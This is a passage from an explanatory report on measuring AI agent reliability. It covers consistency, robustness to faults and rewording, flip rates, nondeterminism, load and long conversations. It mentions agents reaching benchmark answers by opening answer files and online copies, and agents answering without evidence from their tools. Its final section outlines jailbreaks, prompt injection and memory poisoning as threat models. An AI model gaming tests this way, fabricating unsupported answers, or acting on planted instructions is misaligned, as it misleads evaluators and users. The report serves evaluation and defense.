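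Three metrics measure robustness. Each is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Three more concern the agent's stated confidence. The last two measure safety by how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, gives the scores of all 15 agents. They cover these ranges:

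| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of resource use | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.96 |
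| Calibration of confidence | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination between successes and failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

An outcome consistency of 0.87 over five runs means that two runs of the same task end differently about 8% of the time, compared with about 28% at a consistency of 0.55. Every agent's mix of actions varied less between runs than the order of those actions. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that agents need more stable planning as well as better choices of action. Token and computing use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

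Tool failures and changed formats did little harm to most agents, but paraphrased requests did more. The most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the same request was reworded. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since rewording a request seems like a smaller disturbance than breaking a tool. They also caution that the faults they tested are only some of those that agents encounter in practice.

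Calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches actual success, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, or how well the confidence score separates successes from failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. On the dashboard, however, ten of the 15 agents have an average severity between 0.50 and 0.61, where 0.50 is the weight of a medium violation, so their violations can't have been mostly minor.

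Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and doesn't always use the same one. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. Consistency typically rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder, depending on the model. It was not usually lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, as one might expect given that models nearly always succeed at easy tasks and fail at hard ones. On hard tasks, Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions, which made their costs less predictable.

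### Has reliability fallen behind accuracy?

The study's main claim is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. Reliability here is the average of scores for consistency, robustness and confidence. It improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks may allow more ways to fail, though the benchmark's difficulty or the test procedure could also explain the difference.

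The accuracy and reliability scales are hard to compare. The agent at the top of the dashboard has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability of 0.87, while the one at the bottom has 16.7% and 0.69. The gap is 58 points in accuracy and only 0.18 in reliability, but the bottom agent could gain at most 0.31 in reliability. The top agent has closed 70% of the bottom agent's distance from perfect accuracy and 58% of its distance from perfect reliability, so reliability still lags, though by much less than the raw gaps suggest. About three quarters of the difference in reliability comes from the confidence score. The two agents are nearly equal in robustness and only 0.10 apart in consistency.

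The team has since corrected a statistical error in its first formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of 0 to every task without a unanimous result. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in two. Under the corrected formula, they score 0.36 and 0.04. With five runs, the formula still slightly overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will score 0.2 on average, not 0, because its observed success rate over five runs can never be exactly 50%.

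The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers. Each task's correct answer was in a file the agent could open, a folder name revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and copies of the answers were online. Agents often went straight to the online copies. After fixing these problems, the team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

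The study has several limitations. Rabanser and colleagues used one set of tools and instructions per benchmark, and a different set-up might give different scores. The language model that judged the violations can make mistakes. Running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look steadier than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy. The study also used only 26 airline tasks, so even a perfectly steady agent that solved 80% of them would have a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 95% for its accuracy on similar tasks.

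### Would a more capable model be reliable anyway?

Reliability needs separate study because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, like the two systems that sorted referral letters. A model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, and building better models would then be enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

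High accuracy guarantees consistency by some measures but not others. Outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that solves 99% of a test's tasks must therefore be consistent on that test by this measure. But if its errors are random, it has only a 37% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. Its accuracy on the original wording also doesn't show how it would handle a paraphrase.

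A consistency score also means little without the accuracy beside it, because a highly consistent agent can be nearly useless. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solved 16.7% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was the fifth highest of the 15, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time. Errors in the test can raise the score too, if they cause the same failure on every run. Before the team repaired its GAIA set-up, for example, a missing software module caused agents to fail every task with an Excel file.

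Some differences between runs do not matter. A system can word its advice differently in two runs and still tell a doctor to start the same drug at the same dose. A word-by-word comparison would count those runs as inconsistent, so testers should compare the decisions. The order of an agent's steps may not matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it may matter to an auditor who has to check how the agent arrived at it. A brainstorming tool is meant to produce varied answers. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users leave out any measure that conflicts with the system's purpose.

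### Flip rates and the AUC

Repeated runs use identical input, but in practice the same facts can reach a system in different forms, because laboratories use different units or a clerk picks a broader diagnosis code. The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes when the form of the input changes. If a hospital flags patients whose risk score is at least 0.50, a drop from 0.52 to 0.49 after a change of units counts as a flip, while a drop from 0.90 to 0.70 does not because the patient is still flagged. Testers can also keep the inputs fixed, move the threshold, and count how many patients' decisions change.

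*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of flip in models that predict illness and compared the flip rates with the area under the curve (AUC), the figure that developers of such models most often report. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. Suppose two ill patients score 0.8 and 0.4, and three well patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show how many patients lie close to a threshold.

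Bellibatlu and colleagues used seven public patient datasets, one simulated and six real. They trained a model on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the other 20%. Each model combined many small decision trees and was built for the study, so none was a product in use. The researchers changed the inputs by adding random noise to the data and multiplying patients' ages by 1.05 or 1.06, to roughly imitate differences between laboratories and units.

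The scheme sets a limit for each measure: an average flip rate under 5% when inputs are changed, a gap of at most 0.05 between the highest and lowest AUC among patient groups, and a flip rate of at most 10% when the threshold is moved. A model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", and the hospital needs to test more patients. The scheme also checks the software's speed and whether its explanations are consistent, and separately examines whether scores follow medical need.

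| Data | AUC | Flip rate, changed inputs | AUC gap between groups | Highest flip rate, moved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 0.961 | 6.4% (fail) | 0.059 (inconclusive) | 19.9% (fail) |
| UCI Heart Disease, 1989 | 0.867 | 7.8% (inconclusive) | 0.118 (inconclusive) | 34.4% (fail) |
| Diabetes 130, 1999–2008 | 0.636 | 0.04% (pass) | 0.262 (fail) | 49.1% (fail) |
| NHIS 2023, diabetes | 0.839 | 1.7% (pass) | 0.183 (fail) | 32.5% (fail) |
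| NHIS 2024, heart disease | 0.836 | 1.1% (pass) | 0.328 (fail) | 22.5% (fail) |
| NHANES 2021–2023, diabetes | 0.964 | 2.7% (pass) | 0.075 (inconclusive) | 9.8% (inconclusive) |
| BRFSS 2024, heart disease | 0.767 | 3.6% (pass) | 0.233 (fail) | 64.2% (fail) |

The last four sets come from American health surveys. Diabetes 130 contains records from 130 US hospitals, and the model predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. Changing the inputs flipped the model's answer in about 8 of the 19,899 test cases, while moving the threshold flipped it in up to 49.1% of them. The AUC differed by 0.262 between the best and worst groups. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the model ranked patients almost at random in some groups.

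The 49.1% is the highest flip rate Bellibatlu and colleagues found when they moved the threshold from 0.50 to other values between 0.10 and 0.90. The number of flips can only grow as the threshold moves further from 0.50, so the maximum comes from one end of that range. A hospital that flags everyone with a risk of 10% or more wants a much longer list than one that starts at 50%, so a difference between the lists isn't a defect. Even if every score were exactly right, a model whose scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would flip 40% of its decisions between those two thresholds. The models were much steadier near 0.50. On the simulated patients, a shift of 0.05 flipped about 2% of decisions, and in all six real datasets, at most 15% of patients had scores within 0.05 of the threshold. For a hospital, the flip rate over the range of thresholds it might choose is more useful than the maximum.

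The pass for changed inputs is also less reassuring than it looks, because noise flips a decision only when the score is near the threshold. If nearly all scores are well below 0.50, almost no decisions flip, and software that never raised an alert would have a flip rate of zero. The flip rate also depends on which changes the tester chooses. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat noise as a baseline and advise hospitals to test the changes they expect, such as a switch to a new edition of the diagnosis codes.

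The 2024 BRFSS survey made a more disruptive change by dropping its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, two of the strongest predictors of heart disease. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the 64.2% flip rate to this change. That is plausible, but heart disease was also nearly three times as common in these data as in NHIS 2024 (21.1% against 7.5%). With more people at moderate risk, more scores would fall between 0.10 and 0.50 even if the questions had been kept.

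A comparison of three types of model on the simulated patients gives clearer evidence that instability does not always show up in the AUC. The models had almost the same AUC, between 0.955 and 0.963, but changed inputs flipped 6.4% of decisions with the original model, 2.7% with logistic regression and 1.9% with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A hospital that chose by AUC alone could end up with more than three times as many flipped decisions as it would have with the random forest.

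The pattern also appeared in a set of German credit applications, where changed inputs flipped 0.9% of decisions and the most extreme threshold flipped 88.5%. The test set had only 200 applicants, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the result as a rough indication. They also acknowledge that their limits are conventions. With a limit of 7.5% for changed inputs, the result for the simulated patients would have been a pass instead of a fail.

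### Misspelled and missing words

Tests of language models typically change the input text. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller model for medical text. The tasks were identifying the sentiment of a tweet, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about a medical note, though BlueBERT did only the first two. Joshi added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, such as "decease" for "disease", or deleted words, each at three strengths.

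In 151 of 270 results, or 56%, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. In 15 results it fell by more than half, and 12 of those came from the GPT model. The 270 results are not 270 questions. They are combinations of model, task, damage and scoring method, and the classification tasks count four times because Joshi scored the same answers in four ways. With one score for each combination, there are 72:

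| Damage | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deletion did the most harm, but a perturbation should leave the right answer unchanged, and deletion can remove information needed to reach it. One of Joshi's examples deletes the words "icterus" and "life", leaving a question about how a drug affected "the patient's scleral and overall quality of". No reader could be sure what that meant. When half the words are missing, a sensible system would ask for them, so a fall in accuracy may reflect the lost information more than any weakness of the model.

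A system's accuracy can stay stable while many of its answers change. Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and typing errors turn 60 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, which Joshi's method would class as stable, but 110 answers have changed, a flip rate of at least 11%. The robustness scores of Rabanser and colleagues have the same weakness because they also compare average accuracies. A tester has to compare the answers one by one to find the flips.

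Some improvements are doubtful too. A model classed an abstract about gallbladder cancer as "neoplasm", the medical term for a tumour, but the label in the answer key was "digestive system disease". Gallbladder cancer is both, so the model's answer was hardly a mistake. When Joshi altered words such as "cancer", the model gave the answer in the key. Joshi concludes that damage can help by removing a distracting word, but "cancer" was the most important word in the text.

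### Right answers without the picture

An answer should change, or at least become less certain, when the evidence for it is removed. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using multiple-choice medical questions that combine a short text with one or more images. They gave six models questions from the journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*, first with the images and then without.

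On the *JAMA* questions, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with images and 82.9% without. Scoring nearly as well without images isn't necessarily a fault, because doctors who reviewed the questions judged that most could be solved from the text. On the *NEJM* questions its score fell further, from 80.9% to 67.6%. Gu and colleagues then picked out 175 *NEJM* questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many simply asked for the diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 37.7% on these without the image, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about as well. With 175 questions, that margin over guessing is too large to be luck.

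To find out where the right answers came from, Gu and colleagues altered the options. GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Options | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Same options, new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options taken from other questions | 90.9% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the wrong options were replaced but the right answer stayed on the list. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell to the level of guessing, so it must have relied on the original wrong options, not just on recognising a familiar right answer. With the image, the replacement made the questions easier because the new options had nothing to do with the picture.

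The evidence on the order of the options is weaker. Without images, reordering the options lowered the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 by 4 to 6 points, or about 7 to 11 questions each, but didn't change the score of the smaller o4-mini. With images, every model's score changed by less than 5 points, and most rose. Gu and colleagues concede that chance could explain these small changes. In their summary, they nevertheless describe leading models as flipping answers after trivial changes, which average scores can't establish.

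GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models tested, scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. That score would rank last on a leaderboard, even though a refusal would be the best response for a doctor who forgot to attach a scan, because it would reveal a mistake that a plausible diagnosis would hide. A test that removes essential evidence should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

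In a final variation, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers instead of reading the image together with the text. They admit that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. One way to separate the two explanations would be to check whether doctors also score lower on the new versions than on the originals.

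## What happens to errors when the system is under load?

A system can give a worse answer to the same question because it is under load. Load can mean many simultaneous requests, a queue of people waiting, tools that have stopped working, or a very long input or conversation. Each causes errors differently, so each needs a separate test.

### Simultaneous requests

A server running a language model groups requests that arrive together into a batch and computes them in parallel, because a single request would leave most of a graphics chip's capacity idle. The batch size rises and falls with traffic, and it can affect the answer to every request in the batch.

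The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions and large numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition. The order of the additions therefore matters. With three digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, the computer loses each 4 when it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough to change the rounded result. The exact answer is 1,008.

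*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme case. A program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 slightly different totals, though the correct total was zero.

Language models' results vary because the batch size varies. In a large batch, each core can do the whole of one request's sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Many engineers instead blame the chip's parallel cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this doesn't explain the variation. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time.

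The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change a language model's advice. The model scores every possible next word (or part of a word), and at a temperature of zero it always picks the one with the highest score. If "urgent" and "routine" have almost equal scores in a triage assistant, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. It then bases the rest of its advice on that word.

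To see how often outputs diverge, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

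Both birthplaces are correct, so 80 texts don't amount to 80 different answers. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They changed the batch size and the number and type of chips, again at a temperature of zero, and the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, so an early difference can affect more of the steps that follow.

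Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the relevant calculations so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical, but generating text took longer. On a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. Neither version was fully optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a second implementation of the same approach, in a widely used program for serving models.

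The fix lets an investigator rerun a disputed case and see the same advice, provided the hospital has kept the same software version and type of chip, but it doesn't make answers more accurate.

An operator can test for this kind of load by running a fixed set of cases twice at quiet times and again at a busy time, then comparing the decisions case by case. If 2% of decisions differ between the two quiet runs and 5% differ between a quiet run and the busy one, the extra 3 percentage points are probably due to traffic.

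### Late answers

A correct answer that arrives too late is a failure if the requirement includes a deadline. Delays also grow much faster than traffic. Suppose a single server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and takes 2 seconds on average. If requests arrive at random and the service times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), the share of requests that take longer than t seconds, including the wait, is

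e^(−(1 − u)t/s)

where s is the mean service time and u is the utilisation, the share of time for which the server is busy.

| Utilisation | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over 30 seconds | Time within which 99% of answers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 seconds | 0.06% | 18 seconds |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 5% | 46 seconds |
| 90% | 20 seconds | 22% | 92 seconds |
| 95% | 40 seconds | 47% | 184 seconds |

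Raising utilisation from 50% to 90% less than doubles the traffic, but it makes answers that take longer than 30 seconds about 400 times as common. If a clinic needs a right answer within 30 seconds and 5% of the answers are wrong, the system fails in about 5% of cases at 50% utilisation and 26% at 90%. An evaluator who scored only the content of the answers would report a 5% error rate at both levels.

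Real services use many servers and large batches, so their figures will differ, but their delays also rise steeply as they approach capacity. Engineers therefore look at tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests, which the mean doesn't show. They usually express it as the time within which 99% of answers arrive. Tail latency matters even more for an agent that calls several services in turn. If each service is slow once in 100 calls, independently of the others, an agent that makes ten calls will get at least one slow response in about 10% of its tasks.

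MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI hardware and software, sets such limits on response time. In its server test, requests arrive at random, and the score is the highest request rate at which 99% of requests still meet the limits. For the language model Llama 2 70B, the standard limits are 2 seconds for the first token and 0.2 seconds for each one after that, while a stricter version for interactive use allows 0.45 and 0.04 seconds. MLPerf measures accuracy in a separate run, so a hospital that wants to know whether its system's advice gets worse at peak traffic has to score the answers it collects during its own load test.

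Retries can turn a delay into a collapse. Suppose a server is at 80% utilisation when a fault makes one request in five fail, and users resend each failed request until it succeeds. The server then has to process 25% more requests, which takes it to 100% utilisation, where the queue grows without limit. A load test should therefore include the retries that users and other software would make.

### Failing tools and services

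Besides being slow, tools can break or return wrong data. Testers reproduce these failures through fault injection, in which a program between the agent and its tools passes most calls through and interferes with some. It might return an error message, delay the response, cut it short or change a value. The tester also decides how long the fault lasts. A transient fault affects one call, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault continues until somebody repairs the tool.

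Medical agents have done badly in tests that inject faults. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added six classes of fault to public test tasks in which an agent has to find information about a patient and update the record. They counted only tasks that an agent could solve when its tools worked. With faults, the nine model configurations failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs. Failures included forbidden changes to records as well as wrong answers.

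Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on reported incidents, because a tester who invents the faults influences the result. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A language model classified 57,240 discussions in the public repositories of 1,774 MCP tool servers, and two researchers checked a sample. Of the failures used in the test, 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or unusable data and 10% were delays or missing responses.

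The team tested two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent programs on 25 tasks. With faults, the mean score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished about 93% of their runs, so an operator who monitored only crashes and time-outs would have seen little wrong.

Part of the fall was unavoidable because more than 90% of the injected faults were permanent, and no agent can retrieve data from a tool that never works. Iannillo and colleagues call this mix a stress profile because people are more likely to report a lasting fault than a passing one. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. This suggests that a bigger model isn't a remedy, though two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

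In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools. This also happened in 21 of the matching runs without faults, so faults were not the main cause. Such answers complicate the scoring, because an agent that never calls a tool isn't affected by a broken one and will seem robust.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) handles a similar problem by excluding trials in which the planned fault never occurred. Only the remaining 1,694 of 1,920 trials had any exposure to the fault, in the sense used earlier.

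The distinction in that study's title helps explain why results differ so much. A loud fault, such as an error message, shows the agent that something is wrong. A quiet fault returns data that look normal but are incomplete, out of date or false. *OccuBench* (2026) compares the two in nine leading models on simulated professional tasks. The average completion rate was 67.5% without faults, 62.6% with explicit errors such as time-outs, and 53.4% with quiet faults such as truncated data and missing fields. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 71.5% to 53.9% with quiet faults.

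Tool failures did little harm to most agents in the Princeton tests, but 90% of the faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected were time-outs, server errors, refusals because of too many requests, or network errors. An agent can see all of these failures when they happen. It could do well on that test and still accept last week's laboratory result as today's.

Remedies for faults that produce an error message, such as time-outs, don't necessarily work for faults that go unreported, such as stale data. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) added automatic retries to the weakest of five agents. Its success rate on time-outs rose from as low as 30% to 100%, but with stale data it stayed at 3 or 4 cases in 10 whatever they tried, because asking an outdated database again gives the same outdated answer.

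Retries are also risky when a tool changes something. Suppose an agent orders a drug and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the order went through, so retrying may duplicate it, and not retrying may leave the patient without the drug. The safe course is to check whether the order exists before retrying.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports a test of software that checks tool calls in this way. On a task of activating a customer's account, an ordinary agent's success rate fell from 92% when there were few faults to 64% when there were many, while an agent with the checks succeeded every time. On an invoicing task, the checks made almost no difference because the ordinary agent already succeeded in at least 96% of runs. The medical agents gained more consistently. A similar safeguard by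 Zhan and colleagues, which verifies what an agent reads and whether an uncertain change went through, raised the safe success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

### Plotting success against stress

To see whether a system degrades gradually or collapses, a tester has to measure success at several levels of stress and plot the results. A score at a single fault rate doesn't show the difference. A gradual decline gives staff time to notice and switch to another procedure, whereas a system that collapses may perform almost normally until just before it fails.

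In a simple illustrative model, a task needs ten tool calls, each call fails independently with the same probability, and one failed call ruins the task. The second column below applies to an agent that never retries, and the third to one that retries each failed call once.

| Share of calls that fail | Success without retries | Success with one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 98% |
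| 10% | 35% | 90% |
| 20% | 11% | 66% |

Retries would appear to make little difference in a test at a 1% fault rate but would appear essential at 10%. They don't help if the fault is permanent, because the second call fails too.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) proposes extending the curve to three dimensions: the number of repeated runs that must all succeed, the strength of changes to the wording, and the rate of tool faults. This would show whether stresses that are harmless separately do damage together. In Gupta's tests on 20 office and shopping tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, had a pass rate of 96.9% without stress and 84% when reworded requests coincided with faults.

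Gupta defined four fault levels but ran only two, none and medium, so the results cannot distinguish a steady decline from a sudden collapse. Some of the comparisons also involve few failures. Gupta concludes that limits on the number of requests do the most harm, but agents failed 5 of 80 runs with those limits and 1 of 80 with time-outs, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance could also explain why agents with a simple design recovered from a larger share of faults (38 of 47) than agents that also reviewed their own mistakes (35 of 52).

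Larger differences appear between agent programs built in different ways. AgentChaos, a testing tool by Tan and colleagues (2026), injects faults into the language model's replies before they reach the agent program. It has 65 fault settings, including errors, time-outs, empty or truncated replies and garbled text. The table shows, for four agent programs, the average drop in percentage points in the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt.

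| Program | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Seed 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder lost more than twice as much as most of the other systems with every model. It is a pipeline in which one step plans, the next writes the code and another corrects it, so a truncated plan spoils every later step. According to the project's AgentChaos documentation, a single early fault lowered the success of pipeline systems by up to 84 points. A medical assistant that summarises a record, extracts the findings and recommends a treatment would have the same weakness unless a later step went back to the original record.

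In the figures on the project's website, MapCoder ranks last with all four models, but EvoMAC loses the least with Claude and the second most with the other three. These figures contradict the website's broader claim that the programs rank identically with every model and that robustness therefore depends on the design and not the model. They show only that MapCoder's design is fragile with all four models.

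### Faults in the provider's own service

A hospital or airline that uses a provider's language model also depends on servers it can't inspect. In September 2025 Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers during August and early September.

One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the software miss the most probable next word.

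Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of high demand. The three faults were errors in running the service, and only the first was related to managing load. The models kept answering throughout, and Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped, which made users' complaints seem inconsistent.

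Small declines are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose an operator knows that 5% of answers are normally wrong and checks 200 a day. If a fault spoils 0.8% of answers, the error rate rises to about 5.8%, which is well within the daily variation. The operator would need to check roughly 3,200 answers before the rise stood out. If the fault spoils 16%, the error rate rises to about 20%, and the increase is obvious within a day. Sending the same test cases every day is more efficient, because differences between patients no longer obscure a change in the service.

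Few operators publish such records. Pan and colleagues note that most studies of injected tool faults and recovery are preprints that rely on simulated tasks or on faults the researchers constructed. They know of no repository that links failures in live use to the amount of use, the software version and the tools involved. The fault experiments described above also used test tasks rather than live work in hospitals, banks or benefits offices. Without data from live use, a hospital can learn from these experiments how an agent reacts to a truncated laboratory report, but not how often its own staff will encounter one.

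### Long inputs and conversations

Load can also come from a single user. A doctor may paste in a patient's entire history, or a customer may take 30 messages to explain a problem. An evaluator can test the effect of long inputs by asking the same question about a laboratory result, first with the result alone and then with it at different points in 10, 100 and 1,000 pages of other records. The added pages must not change the right answer. The evaluator also has to check that the software passed the whole input to the model, because software that drops the oldest pages without warning causes a different kind of failure from a model that receives them but fails to use them.

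Conversations are harder to test because the next message depends on the last answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dealt with this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed the pieces over several messages. The tasks included writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received the full instruction at once.

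The team ran each task ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. It measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly the best a model could do on a task, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For example, if a model's 90th and 10th percentiles were 90 and 70 points with the full instruction but 80 and 35 in conversation, its ability would have fallen by 10 points and its unreliability would have risen from 20 to 45. In the study, ability fell by about 15%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next.

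The models did almost as well as normal when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting the text was not itself the problem. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept those assumptions after the user supplied the missing facts. The same pattern would be dangerous in a medical conversation, where a patient may mention a drug allergy only in the fifth message. A practical precaution is to collect the facts first, then give them to the model together in a new request.

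The 15 models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the 39% is not an estimate for current models. The simulated user was also more passive than many real people, who may notice a wrong assumption and correct it. But real users change their minds and contradict themselves. Pan and colleagues cite a study of conversations under adversarial pressure that found abrupt shifts of meaning sharply raised the risk of an inconsistent answer.

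Long conversations contain more errors than short ones even if the chatbot's accuracy doesn't fall, because they contain more answers. To find out whether accuracy falls, an operator should compare the error rate per answer early and late in conversations. But the later answers come only from conversations that lasted that long, and those may concern the hardest problems. A fairer test is to ask the system the same question at the start of some conversations and after 50 messages in others, with all the facts unchanged.

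## How is a system tested against people who try to make it fail?

People who want a system to fail actively look for cases it handles badly. A customer who isn't entitled to a refund can reword the request until an airline's chatbot grants it, and only has to succeed once. Testers therefore look for the worst result that a capable opponent can obtain within a stated limit, such as 100 messages or a day of computing time, rather than the average result over ordinary conversations.

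### Describing the opponent

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know, what they can change and how many times they can try. For the chatbot, the attacker might be a customer with no inside knowledge who wants an undeserved refund, can type anything, and can send 100 messages before the airline blocks the account.

How easily attackers can make a system fail depends heavily on how much they know about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. Some attackers see only the system's answers. Others also see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, so they can tell when a change to the input has brought the model closer to failing, even if its answer stays the same. At the highest level, attackers have the whole model and can calculate which changes to the input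 will affect the output most. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access.

The attacker may be the user or someone else. In a jailbreak, users try to get around the rules the system's designer has set. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the system will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the system act against its user. Pan and colleagues point out that attackers can also plant material in an agent's document store or long-term memory, where it may influence the agent's actions much later.

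Decision-support systems may also face false statements in a record, such as an invented rule about when a drug is safe, and users who keep insisting that a correct answer is wrong. A fraudster could cause either problem deliberately, but a doctor who pastes in an outdated guideline or a patient who believes a myth could do so without malice.

### Attack success rate

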